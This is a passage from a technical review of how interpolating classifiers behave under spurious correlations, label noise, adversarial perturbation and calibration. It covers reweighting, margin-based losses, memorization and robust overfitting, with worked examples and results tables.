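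Interpolation doesn't cause all of this error. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the classifier with the lowest possible average error also relies on the spurious feature, and it misclassifies about 90 per cent of the minority. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, where relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss on the training distribution. Low minority error therefore requires a different training objective. The usual change is to reweight the loss, but interpolation can cancel the effect of reweighting.

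### Why the loss weights stop mattering

The usual remedy is to multiply each training point's loss by the inverse of its group's share. In the example, each minority point then counts 99 times as much as a majority point. The two groups have equal total weight, so the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. A classifier without noise features will use the core feature and have an error of about 16 per cent in each group.

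If the classifier can fit every label, reweighting has no effect in the limit of long training with logistic loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) give a short argument for whole-number weights in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. Copies don't change which classifier has the largest margin, and gradient descent converges in direction to that classifier. They credit the general result to Xu, Ye and Ruan, who also proved a version for multilayer networks under separability assumptions.

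The logistic loss at a large score m is close to exp(−m), and

99 × exp(−m) = exp(−(m − 4.6))

A weight of 99 therefore has the same effect as lowering the example's score by 4.6. This matters when scores are around 5 but hardly at all when they are around 1,000. Because scores grow only with the logarithm of the number of training steps, the weights lose their influence slowly. Early stopping or a ridge penalty can preserve some of that influence by keeping the scores small, but the classifier may then no longer fit every label.

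Reweighting also fails with squared loss, because every interpolator has zero loss under any set of weights and gradient descent from zero still converges to the minimum-norm interpolator.

Removing majority examples does change the solution. Sagawa and colleagues recommend subsampling, which deletes examples at random until all groups are equally large. In the example, this leaves 100 examples from each group. Relying on the spurious feature would now require memorizing half the data, so the shortest classifier uses mainly the core feature, and the error in both groups is about 16 per cent. However, subsampling discards 98 per cent of the training data and raises the average error from 1 to 16 per cent.

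### Losses and margins that favour the minority

Wang and colleagues keep all the data and replace the exponential tail of the loss with a polynomial one, such as 1/m at large scores. For a tail of 1/m^α, gradient descent on separable data converges to the direction that minimizes

Σ wᵢ/mᵢ^α

where wᵢ is the weight of example i and mᵢ its score under a weight vector of length 1. Doubling all the scores divides every term by the same number, so the weights keep their influence however long training lasts.

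The best weights differ from the usual ones. Wang and colleagues analyse two classes whose centres are at right angles. The majority class has τ times as many training examples as the minority class, but the two are equally common at test time. The usual weight for a minority example is τ, but they prove that a weight of about τ³ gives a low test error for α = 1.

The cube arises because high-dimensional inputs are nearly orthogonal. With the weight vector written as Σ cᵢyᵢxᵢ, the score mᵢ is therefore proportional to cᵢ, and training minimizes Σ wᵢ/cᵢ for a fixed Σ cᵢ². This makes cᵢ proportional to the cube root of wᵢ. For both classes to have the same total influence, each minority example needs a cᵢ τ times as large, and so a weight of τ³.

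Suppose there are 90 majority and 10 minority examples in 1,000,000 dimensions, the noise in each coordinate has variance 1, and each class centre has a squared length of 1,000. This calculation gives the following errors:

| Loss | Weight on each minority example | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | any | 16% | below 0.1% |
| 1/m | 9 | 4% | below 0.1% |
| 1/m | 729 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

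These classifiers all fit every training label. Wang and colleagues prove that when the classes are sufficiently imbalanced, the maximum-margin classifier has a balanced test error of at least 1/8, even in some cases where training with cubed weights gives an error that tends to zero. The two theorems cover unequal class sizes but not spurious features.

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, keep the exponential tail and change the margins instead. Their loss on an example with score m is

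ω log(1 + exp(ι − Δm))

with separate values of ω, ι and Δ for each class or group. They prove that on separable data ω and ι have no effect on the limiting direction of a linear classifier. The multiplier Δ does, because the classifier has to raise m further to reach the same loss if Δ is small. If Δ is 1/9 for the minority and 1 for the majority, the limiting classifier gives the minority a required margin nine times as large. In the example above, this is the same classifier as the one with cubed weights.

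The multiplier has the opposite effect at the start of training, when all scores are zero. Each example's gradient is then proportional to Δ, so a minority example with Δ = 1/9 has only a ninth of the influence of a majority example. Kini and colleagues therefore combine the multiplier with a larger ι for the minority, which speeds up learning early on and stops mattering later.

Kini and colleagues also calculate the resulting trade-offs for Gaussian data. With classes of unequal size, the margin ratio that minimizes the average of the two class errors also makes those errors equal. With groups of unequal size, the ordinary maximum-margin classifier has the lowest average error but the largest gap between the groups' error rates on positive examples. Giving the minority group a larger margin narrows the gap but raises the average error. The margin ratio that closes the gap entirely increases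 with the number of dimensions per training example. Like subsampling, setting these margins requires knowing each training example's group.

### Problems in which no linear interpolator is robust

A better choice of loss can't always help. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, study training data from two environments, such as two hospitals. Each input is

yμ_c + θyμ_s + Gaussian noise

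where μ_c is the core signal and μ_s a spurious signal at right angles to it. The number θ is 1 in one environment and lower in the other. The robust error is the highest error for any θ between −1 and 1.

A linear classifier with weights v has a robust error of at least 1/2 if v·μ_s ≥ v·μ_c, because setting θ to −1 then cancels or reverses the core signal. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) derives a similar formula for a Gaussian mixture, in which worst-group error rises with alignment to the spurious signal and falls with alignment to the core signal.

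Wald and colleagues prove that in some high-dimensional problems of this kind, every learning rule that separates the training data by a chosen positive margin has a robust error of at least 1/2, with 99 per cent probability. In the same problems, a two-stage method that doesn't always fit the data can bring the robust error as close to zero as desired. The weights μ_c would fit the training data and be robust, but a learner can't distinguish them from other interpolators.

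The proof first shows that a learner gains almost nothing by using directions outside the span of the training inputs, because it has no information about the signals there. Within the span, the weight vector is a combination of training examples. Fitting the environment with θ = 1 by a positive margin requires a minimum total weight on its examples, each of which contains a μ_s component. If the spurious signal is strong enough compared with the core signal, the weight vector therefore aligns more with μ_s than with μ_c.

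The theorem also requires the second environment to contain little evidence against the spurious signal. With 1,000 examples from each environment and the largest margin the theorem covers, θ in the second environment can't be below about −0.01. If θ is −1 there, which fully reverses the spurious signal, the second environment can have at most about 1/4,600 as many examples as the first.

The theorem applies to linear classifiers. Wald and colleagues require a positive margin because a flexible model could interpolate by taking any robust classifier and adding exceptions at the training points that classifier gets wrong, without noticeably changing its error on a subgroup. Interpolation alone therefore need not increase subgroup error, whereas Paleka and Sanyal's lower bound on adversarial error covers every interpolator.

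### Why rare examples may need memorizing

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that avoiding memorization can itself harm rare subgroups. In his model, the inputs fall into many subpopulations, each with one true label. The learner is given the list of subpopulation frequencies, but not which frequency belongs to which subpopulation. When the list is long-tailed, rare subpopulations together make up a substantial share of the probability, so many training examples are singletons, the only examples from their subpopulations.

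Feldman defines the memorization of example i as the probability that the trained model gives i its training label, minus the same probability when i is left out of training. If a singleton's label can't be predicted from the other examples, the learner can fit it reliably only by memorizing it.

With correct labels, each singleton that the learner fails to fit raises its expected error above the optimum by

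τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation and n is the number of training examples. This is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. An error on the singleton costs that much because the learner repeats it on every future input from the same subpopulation.

To see why the learner should fit even useless examples, suppose n = 1,000, half of the probability belongs to 500 subpopulations with frequency 1/1,000, and the other half belongs to 500,000 subpopulations with frequency 1/1,000,000. The training set will contain about 184 singletons from the more common kind and 500 from the very rare kind. Memorizing the 500 barely lowers the learner's error. But the learner can't tell the two kinds apart, and if it skips all the singletons and guesses between two labels, its error rises by about 9 percentage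 points.

Feldman gives a similar figure for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 examples and two classes, guessing on the singletons adds 4 percentage points to an optimal error of 8.5 per cent. The effect depends on subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. Feldman proves that if every subpopulation is either much more common or much rarer than that, ignoring singletons adds almost nothing to the error.

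#### Rare correct examples and mislabelled ones

*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research, describes mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare subpopulations as statistically indistinguishable at training time. Feldman shows that the learner should still fit a singleton if its observed label is more likely to be correct than any other. Not fitting it then raises the expected error by τ₁ times the difference between the probabilities of the observed label and the next most likely label. If 10 per cent of labels in a two-class problem are flipped at random and nothing else is known about the subpopulation, this difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

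If a subpopulation has 20 examples and one of them has a different label from the rest, the other 19 indicate the probable label, so memorizing the exception is unnecessary and can do harm. Feldman's argument therefore supports memorizing singletons, including some with wrong labels, but not fitting every noisy label. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also warns that memorization can reduce accuracy when label noise is high, and says it is unclear how far such theorems apply to more typical data sets.

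#### When memorizing helps the rest of a subgroup

Memorizing helps in Feldman's model but not in that of Sagawa and colleagues, because a memorized label affects different predictions in the two models. Feldman assumes that a prediction at a training example carries over, at least partly, to the rest of its subpopulation, which he calls coupling. The added error from not fitting an example is proportional to the strength of this coupling. He proves that coupling is strong for linear classifiers that approximately maximize the margin, provided that inputs from the same subpopulation are similar to each other and nearly orthogonal to inputs from other subpopulations.

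In the model of Sagawa and colleagues, the classifier memorizes a minority example through noise features that no other example shares. It gets the training example right but fresh minority inputs wrong, so accuracy on the two is almost uncoupled, and Feldman's bound implies no benefit from memorization. The same applies to an interpolator with a narrow spike at each training point, because a spike narrow enough to keep a wrong label from affecting other inputs also prevents a correct label from helping them.

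Where coupling is strong, limits on memorization harm small groups most. Suppose a minority group has 100 training examples and a majority group has 9,900, and each consists of 100 equally common subpopulations. About 37 of the minority's subpopulations will be singletons, but almost none of the majority's will. If a two-class learner guesses on singletons instead of memorizing them, the minority's error rises from about 18 to 37 per cent, while the majority's barely changes. Average error rises by less than 0.2 percentage points. Feldman uses this kind of argument to explain why, in experiments, model compression and differential privacy, which limits any single example's influence on training, reduced accuracy most for less common groups.

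*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorization may also let a model combine rare features from separate examples.

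## Experiments on label noise and adversarial error in neural networks

Neural networks that fit randomly flipped labels become much easier to attack, even when their test error hardly changes. Sanyal and colleagues showed this on handwritten digits in 2020 and added photographs in the version published a year later. Their training sets were too small for the covering theorems to explain the effect.

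Experimenters usually estimate adversarial error with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). It changes an input in small steps that raise the network's loss, keeping the total change within the perturbation budget. PGD can miss a perturbation that would succeed, so it gives a lower bound on adversarial error. Most of the budgets below limit the change to each pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

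### Flipped labels on digits and photographs

The simplest experiment used two MNIST images, one of a 0 and one of a 1. Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 training examples, each a copy of one of these images with independent Gaussian noise added to every pixel. They flipped some of the labels and trained a network with four fully connected layers. They attacked it using 400 PGD steps and perturbations of up to 64/255, about a quarter of the pixel range.

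The outcome depended on the variance of the pixel noise, as Sanyal and colleagues report in the published version:

| Pixel noise variance | Fit to flipped labels | Test error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Poor | Low | Low |
| 0.3 | Begins once enough labels are flipped | Very low | Rises rapidly once fitting begins |
| 0.5 | Complete | Rises | Rises more |

At a variance of 0.1, flipped labels do little harm because the network fails to fit them. At an intermediate variance of 0.3, the network fits some of them, and its test error barely rises but its adversarial error jumps. The preprint describes this pattern at a variance of 1 instead of 0.3, so the exact value is less certain than the pattern.

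Sanyal and colleagues then assigned random labels to some of the images in the full MNIST training set and trained a convolutional network on the result. The published version repeats this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19. In every case, adversarial error rose sharply with label noise, while test error rose much more slowly. Because test error still rose, the overfitting was not strictly benign.

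These results appear as curves, without tables. To estimate effective dimension, Paleka and Sanyal took figures from the DenseNet121 curves, where 10 per cent label noise gave 80 per cent adversarial error at a perturbation budget of 0.004. That is only about one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image.

### How fitted noise makes attacks easier

In Sanyal and colleagues' theorem, an adversary moves a test input onto a nearby mislabelled example. To look for this in the two-image task, they projected the activations of the network's last hidden layer onto two dimensions. Most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples. For instance, an altered 0 that the network classified as a 1 landed near the 0s mislabelled as 1 in the training set.

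Adversarial error also rose as the network memorized the wrong labels. By iteration 20 of training, it had learned the correct labels but not the wrong ones, and far fewer attacks succeeded than at iteration 160, when it had fitted all the labels. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that early stopping can reduce adversarial error by preventing a network from memorizing noise.

But the clustering occurs in the network's internal representation, not among the images. With a noise variance of 0.3, two noisy copies of the same image typically differ by about 2.6 in the pixel where they differ most, which is ten times the budget, so the adversary can't reach a training example and the theorem's argument doesn't apply. Some clustering in the last layer is also unavoidable, because the network separates the classes linearly there, so inputs with the same predicted class must lie on the same side of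 the boundary. The change during training is better evidence that fitting the wrong labels matters.

The mechanism is probably closer to the one in linear models. Sanyal and colleagues note that the network uses the pixel noise to fit the flipped labels. An adversary can exploit this by changing many pixels slightly, without moving the input near any particular training example.

In a small experiment, Paleka and Sanyal drew 50 points with three coordinates, of which the first determines the class and the third hardly varies. They flipped 10 per cent of the labels and trained a network with 1,000 hidden units until it fitted every label. Where the third coordinate was zero, the wrong labels accounted for only small vulnerable areas. But moving a point by 0.04 along the third coordinate, in one direction or the other, could change almost any prediction. The pattern appeared in all three repetitions.

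The T-shaped classifiers in Paleka and Sanyal's theory behave this way. This behaviour also fits the weighting identity, because the third coordinate hardly varies.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) provides indirect support from photographs. It describes training three networks on the Caltech101 image set with the original labels and with five levels of random label noise. As the noise increased, the networks lost their preference for low-frequency information, such as broad shapes, which is harder to disrupt with small perturbations. The experiment did not measure how often attacks succeeded.

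### What adversarial training leaves unfitted

Sanyal and colleagues argue that adversarial training produces more robust networks partly because it avoids memorizing label noise. To test this, they gave random labels to 15 per cent of the MNIST training set. An ordinary network fitted every label. A network adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 0.3 misclassified 997 training examples, 994 of which had randomized labels.

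The adversarially trained network's training errors fall mostly on mislabelled images, but they cover only a small part of the noise. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so randomizing 15 per cent of the labels affects 9,000. About a tenth of these receive the correct label by chance, which leaves about 8,100 wrong labels. If Sanyal and colleagues used the full set, the network still fitted about 88 per cent of the wrong labels. If they used 50,000 training images, the number that Paleka and Sanyal give, it fitted about 85 per cent. The network would have left most of the noise unfitted only if the training set had fewer than about 15,000 images. Adversarial training therefore probably reduced memorization here without preventing it.

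Sanyal and colleagues also inspected the training errors of robust networks and found wrongly labelled images in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets. Ordinary networks fitted these labels, while the robust networks, trained adversarially or with TRADES, a related method that balances clean accuracy against robustness, fitted none of them. However, this way of finding the images favours wrong labels that the robust networks had failed to fit, so the result doesn't show how many others the robust networks memorized.

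Robust training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Sanyal and colleagues report these figures for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with budgets that limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation:

| Accuracy on unaltered images | Ordinary training | Budget 0.25 | Budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 95.25% | 92.77% | 81.62% |
| Training set | 99.98% | 97.23% | 86.03% |

Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of the loss to rare examples, following Feldman's argument that a learner can't distinguish a rare, correctly labelled example from a mislabelled one. In their data, training images that only the robust network misclassified had higher memorization scores, as Feldman defines them, than is usual for their class. They also found misclassified test images that closely resembled misclassified training images. They selected these pairs by hand, so the pairs illustrate the mechanism but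 don't measure how much of the loss it explains.

Rare examples seem to be only part of the explanation. With robust training at a budget of 1.0, training accuracy is 14.0 percentage points lower than with ordinary training, and test accuracy is 13.6 points lower. If the robust network failed only on one-off images, training accuracy should fall more than test accuracy, because many one-off images have no counterpart in the test set. Much of the loss at this budget probably comes from less unusual images that the network can't classify robustly.

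### Human errors and random errors

Uniformly random label flips are convenient for experiments, but human annotators make mistakes of a different kind. Paleka and Sanyal compared the two kinds of label noise on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) that annotators had relabelled. A majority vote decided each label, which left about 9 per cent of labels wrong on CIFAR-10 and about 40 per cent on CIFAR-100.

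Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet34 networks to fit every label, using either the human labels, labels with random errors at the same rate, or the original labels. Random errors reduced robustness to PGD attacks more than human errors did on both data sets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorized the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. A network can therefore fit wrong labels without much additional adversarial error, even when nearly one label in ten is wrong.

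They attribute this to people mostly mislabelling unusual images, which few test inputs resemble. In each class, the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images had higher memorization scores than average, which supports this explanation and agrees with their theorem on errors confined to rare inputs. But human errors may also be easier to fit because annotators tend to confuse classes that look alike, so a network may need to distort its decision boundary less to reproduce their mistakes. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the images' rarity from that of the classes' similarity. Flipping labels at random on the same images that people mislabelled could separate the two.

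### Robust overfitting during adversarial training

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that during adversarial training, robust test error (their term for adversarial error on test images) falls at first and then rises, while the loss on adversarially altered training images keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, robust test error reached its minimum of 43.2 per cent shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), then rose to 51.4 per cent by the end of training.

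Over the same period, error on unaltered test images fell slightly. Rice and colleagues report the following figures, where "best" refers to the point in training with the lowest robust test error:

| Data set | Budget | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Standard error, best | Standard error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
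| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

In the first three rows, the network becomes less robust without any sign of it in the average test error. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, both kinds of error rose, although the final figures varied widely from one pass through the data to the next.

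Early stopping removed most of the harm. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and stopped when robust error on them was lowest. A ResNet18 trained this way had a robust test error of 46.9 per cent, compared with 46.7 per cent when the test set itself was used to choose the stopping point. The gain was large enough to change comparisons between methods. TRADES had reported a robust error of 43.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, which researchers considered a substantial advance. With the same architecture and attack, plain adversarial training reached 42.3 per cent when stopped at its best point. TRADES also depended on early stopping, and its error rose to 50.6 per cent when training continued.

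Other remedies did less on their own than early stopping. With full-length training, the best penalty on squared weight length left robust error at 55.2 per cent. Masking out patches of the training images gave 48.8 per cent, and blending pairs of images gave 49.1 per cent. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels supplied by another classifier, gave an average of 47.1 per cent but with large fluctuations. Combining this last method with early stopping reduced robust error to 40.2 per cent, the only clear improvement on early stopping alone.

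Rice and colleagues varied the width of the network in these experiments and found that beyond a certain size, extra width lowered robust error both at the best point in training and at the end. At every width, robust error was still higher at the end than at the best point. Adding parameters and training longer therefore had opposite effects, even though both make it easier to fit the training set. In Hassani and Javanmard's random features model, by contrast, adding features beyond a certain number raised adversarial risk.

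#### Explanations since 2025

Later work has reproduced robust overfitting but offers competing explanations for it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment at budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 and finds that the effect is worse at larger budgets. It cites label noise as one of the earlier explanations and proposes another based on the features networks learn for each class.

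*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares networks at their most robust point with the same networks at the end of training. Between these points, the networks lose robustness on some test images, although they still classify the unaltered versions correctly. The paper's explanation is that the network keeps the useful features but also memorizes noise in the training inputs, which an adversary can exploit. This closely resembles the effect of benign overfitting on adversarial risk in linear models, but it doesn't require wrong labels. However, the comparison can't isolate the role of this noise, because the network also changed in other ways between the two points.

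Another possible explanation for robust overfitting is the limited size of the training set. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) studies a method that trains against the worst data distribution within a fixed distance of the training data. This method also suffers from robust overfitting. The paper attributes this mainly to ignoring statistical error, the difference between a finite sample and the population, and proposes protecting against that error as well.

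Robust overfitting also differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against a single-step attack suddenly loses almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks. Rice and colleagues separate the two because catastrophic overfitting comes from training against too weak an attack, and a stronger attack can reveal it on the training set. Robust overfitting appears only on test data, under the same attack used in training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) nevertheless proposes a single framework for reducing both, along with ordinary overfitting.

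Adversarially trained networks can also overfit without much harm under some conditions. Zhang and colleagues tested their theory of vision transformers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, using a stronger version of PGD. As they varied the number of training examples and the strength of the class signal relative to noise, they found a sharp transition in both clean and robust accuracy, in line with their theory. But their perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 was only 1 per cent of the signal's length, and the theory assumes correct labels. The results are therefore compatible with the harm that Rice and colleagues found at larger budgets and with the harm from randomly flipped labels.

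### Label noise as a cause of adversarial error

Injecting random label noise gives good evidence of causation because the images and the training method stay the same, so any rise in adversarial error comes from the altered labels. The two-image task also suggests that the harm comes from fitting the wrong labels, not just from their presence. Adversarial error stayed low when the network couldn't fit them, and also early in training, before it had fit them.

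This design measures only the adversarial error that the injected noise adds. Networks trained on the original labels are already vulnerable, and Sanyal and colleagues say that removing noisy labels would not be enough to make them robust. Paleka and Sanyal's comparison supports this for CIFAR-10. If human errors in 9 per cent of the labels add almost no adversarial error, the presumably less common errors in the original labels are unlikely to explain much of the vulnerability that exists without injected noise.

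Sanyal and colleagues suggest that part of the remaining vulnerability comes from the features that networks learn. They tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into broader groups. They trained one network to predict the groups directly and another to predict the 100 classes, then added up the second network's scores within each group. The second network had lower adversarial error at every perturbation size, although both had trained on the same images and had to distinguish the same groups.

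## Experiments on calibration in networks that fit their training data

A neural network that fits every training label is usually well calibrated on its training set and overconfident on new inputs. If training continues long enough, its test calibration error approaches its test error, because its confidence in every prediction gets close to 100%. The clearest evidence comes from small image data sets. Large pretrained image models are often much better calibrated, but they may not fit every training label.

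### Measuring calibration error with bins

Few predictions in a finite test set share exactly the same confidence, so experimenters sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare averages. If bin m holds n_m of the n predictions, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σ (n_m/n) × |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used 15 bins of equal width. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions.

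Binning can bias the measured calibration error upward or downward. Wide bins can bias it downward because errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose half of the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 81 per cent and an accuracy of 86 per cent, while the other half have a confidence of 89 per cent and an accuracy of 84 per cent. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 85 per cent, so the measured gap is zero, although confidence differs from accuracy by 5 points in each half.

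Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because chance differences between accuracy and confidence count as calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions at 70 per cent confidence, its accuracy on them will differ from 70 per cent by about 3.7 points on average. For a version of ECE that squares the gaps, Minderer and colleagues show that this bias is

(1/n) × Σ Var(confidence − correctness), summed over the bins

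where correctness is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The bias grows with the number of bins and is usually smaller for more accurate models. In one comparison of networks after temperature scaling, Minderer and colleagues found that whether ECE rose or fell with classification error depended on the number of bins.

With 15 bins and 10,000 test images, chance adds at most about 1.5 percentage points to the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model. This is small compared with the largest calibration gaps in interpolating networks, but it matters when comparing well-calibrated models.

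### Depth, width and continued training

The claim that modern networks are overconfident comes largely from Guo and colleagues. They compared LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, with much deeper networks such as ResNets. The last column below shows each network's expected calibration error (ECE) divided by its test error, which would be 1 if the network were fully confident in every prediction.

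| Data set | Network | Test error | ECE | ECE/test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 | 15.6% | 3.0% | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 44.9% | 4.9% | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 0.59 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 22.3% | 5.5% | 0.25 |

The deeper networks make fewer errors but are more overconfident. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues also varied the depth and width of a ResNet separately, and ECE grew substantially with both. Strengthening the penalty on squared weight length reduced ECE, even well past the penalty that gave the best accuracy.

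Their explanation, which also appears in the theory of linear classifiers, is that training keeps raising the network's confidence after it has fitted the labels. Higher confidence raises the loss on test examples that the network gets wrong. In a two-class problem, the logarithmic loss for a wrong prediction is 2.3 at 90 per cent confidence and 6.9 at 99.9 per cent.

The effect appeared while a 110-layer ResNet was training on CIFAR-100. After the learning rate was cut at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the test loss dropped and then rose for the rest of training. While the loss was rising, test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent. Accuracy can therefore improve while calibration worsens, and stopping when test error is lowest may leave the network overconfident.

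Guo and colleagues say they can't claim that any of these factors causes miscalibration. A deeper network differs from a shallower one in more than its ability to fit the training set. Most of the miscalibration was also easy to correct, since temperature scaling cut the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent.

### The calibration generalization gap

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, tested the role of fitting more directly. They split test calibration error into two parts:

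test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

The last term is the calibration generalization gap. They make two empirical claims about networks trained with cross-entropy, the multiclass form of logistic loss. Training ECE is usually close to zero, even while the network still makes many training errors. The calibration gap is also usually no larger than the error gap:

|test ECE − training ECE| ≤ |test error − training error|

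In their main experiment, they trained two small vision transformers to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-5m, a set of about six million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. One was trained on the same 10,000 images 100 times and the other on a million different images once, so both processed the same number of images.

| | Repeated images | Fresh images |
|---|---|---|
| Different training images | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
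| Passes through each image | 100 | 1 |
| Final training ECE | near 0 | near 0 |
| Final test ECE | close to test error | near 0 |

Carrell and colleagues call the first network overparameterized and the second underparameterized. But both have the same architecture, so the difference comes from the number of distinct images, not the number of parameters.

Before batch 1,000, the network with repeated images was well calibrated, with training and test ECE both below 0.05, although its test error was above 20 per cent. By batch 992 it was starting to become overconfident, with most of its predictions at 90 per cent confidence or more. Test error kept falling while test ECE rose. By batch 4,032, training error and training ECE were approaching zero and test ECE was close to test error. Stopping early would have given better calibration but more errors.

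Carrell and colleagues also trained networks on sets of eight sizes, between 500 and 10,000 images. Final test ECE increased linearly with final test error. The ECE of the network trained on fresh images stayed at or below about 0.05 over a wide range of test errors, so high test error alone doesn't explain the overconfidence. The relation was again nearly linear with all ten classes. The bound on the calibration gap held for convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers (which process image patches without convolution or attention).

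Once a network has fully interpolated its training data, its training error and training ECE are both about zero, so the bound reduces to test ECE being at most test error. This is true of any classifier that is overconfident at every confidence level, because its confidence can't exceed 100 per cent. It is more informative that the bound also held earlier in training and that the final test ECE came close to it.

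The bound can fail for an underconfident classifier, and Carrell and colleagues don't claim that it is universal. In the earlier example with 1,000,000 dimensions and 10 per cent flipped labels, the logistic classifier fits every label by the time its training scores reach 5. Its calibration gap is then about 0.20, while its error gap is only 0.10.

They also trained without data augmentation (random changes to the training images) or pretraining, and added no label noise. Their networks interpolate, but the results don't show what happens when overfitting is benign.

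#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work supports Carrell and colleagues' account of the end of training, but not the claim that training ECE stays near zero throughout. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) tracked small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. Training ECE began low, rose, and then fell as the networks fitted the data. Test ECE didn't consistently fall with it, and sometimes rose.

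The contrast was greatest with Muon, a training method that evens out the size of the updates in different directions. Training ECE dropped almost to zero while test ECE stayed high. Morosini and colleagues explain this through the margin m, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They consider the lowest margin that an adversary can cause within a fixed distance, m_adv, and prove that with K classes

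ECE ≤ (K − 1) × E exp(−m_adv)

The ordinary margins keep growing on the training set, so calibration error falls there. Every misclassified test input has a negative margin, and training doesn't force that margin up. The bound therefore allows a large calibration error on the test set, but it doesn't prove that one occurs.

Morosini and colleagues propose a training objective that controls these margins, and they report better test calibration without a loss of accuracy. This would improve on earlier training schemes for reducing overconfidence, which tend to lower accuracy according to *h-calibration* (2025). That paper still describes the link between overfitting and overconfidence as hypothesized or observed. Outside image classification, *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.204 for an over-memorized language model and 0.145 for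 a normal one.

### Label noise that reappears on test inputs

Interpolating noisy labels can also change a network's decisions. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) sorted CIFAR-10 images into animals and objects, then labelled 30 per cent of the training cats as objects, which made about 3 per cent of all labels wrong. Although the training labels did not identify cats, a wide ResNet trained to zero training error classified roughly 30 per cent of the test cats as objects, and its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected.

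The same pattern appeared when a share p of one class was relabelled as another. The best possible classifier would keep predicting the original class until p reached one half, then switch to the other. The network instead mislabelled a share close to p of the test images from that class, as if it drew each answer at random from the label probabilities rather than choosing the most likely label.

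Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that interpolating classifiers reproduce label frequencies within any group that they could learn to recognize from the same amount of data. They prove this for the nearest-neighbour rule under mild conditions. In experiments, a fully connected network, which can't reliably distinguish cats from dogs, didn't confine its errors to cats. A ResNet stopped early didn't reproduce the label noise, because it hadn't fitted it.

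This overfitting isn't benign. If the test labels have the same noise, and the network's errors on cats are unrelated to the errors in the test labels, it agrees with the labels of

0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent

of the cats, compared with 70 per cent for the best possible classifier. At full confidence, its calibration error on cats would be 0.42, whereas a fully confident classifier with the best decisions would have an error of 0.30. Against correct test labels, the two values would be 0.30 and 0. Fitted noise can therefore raise calibration error in two ways, by making more predictions wrong and by making the network too sure of them.

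Nakkiran and Bansal studied only the networks' decisions, so these calibration errors assume full confidence. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) derives full confidence for a simplified case where the training set contains every possible input once, each with a randomly drawn noisy label. A model that memorizes these labels is fully confident on every input, so its ECE is 1 minus its accuracy. This case has no unseen inputs, but the paper also reports extreme overconfidence in experiments with long training.

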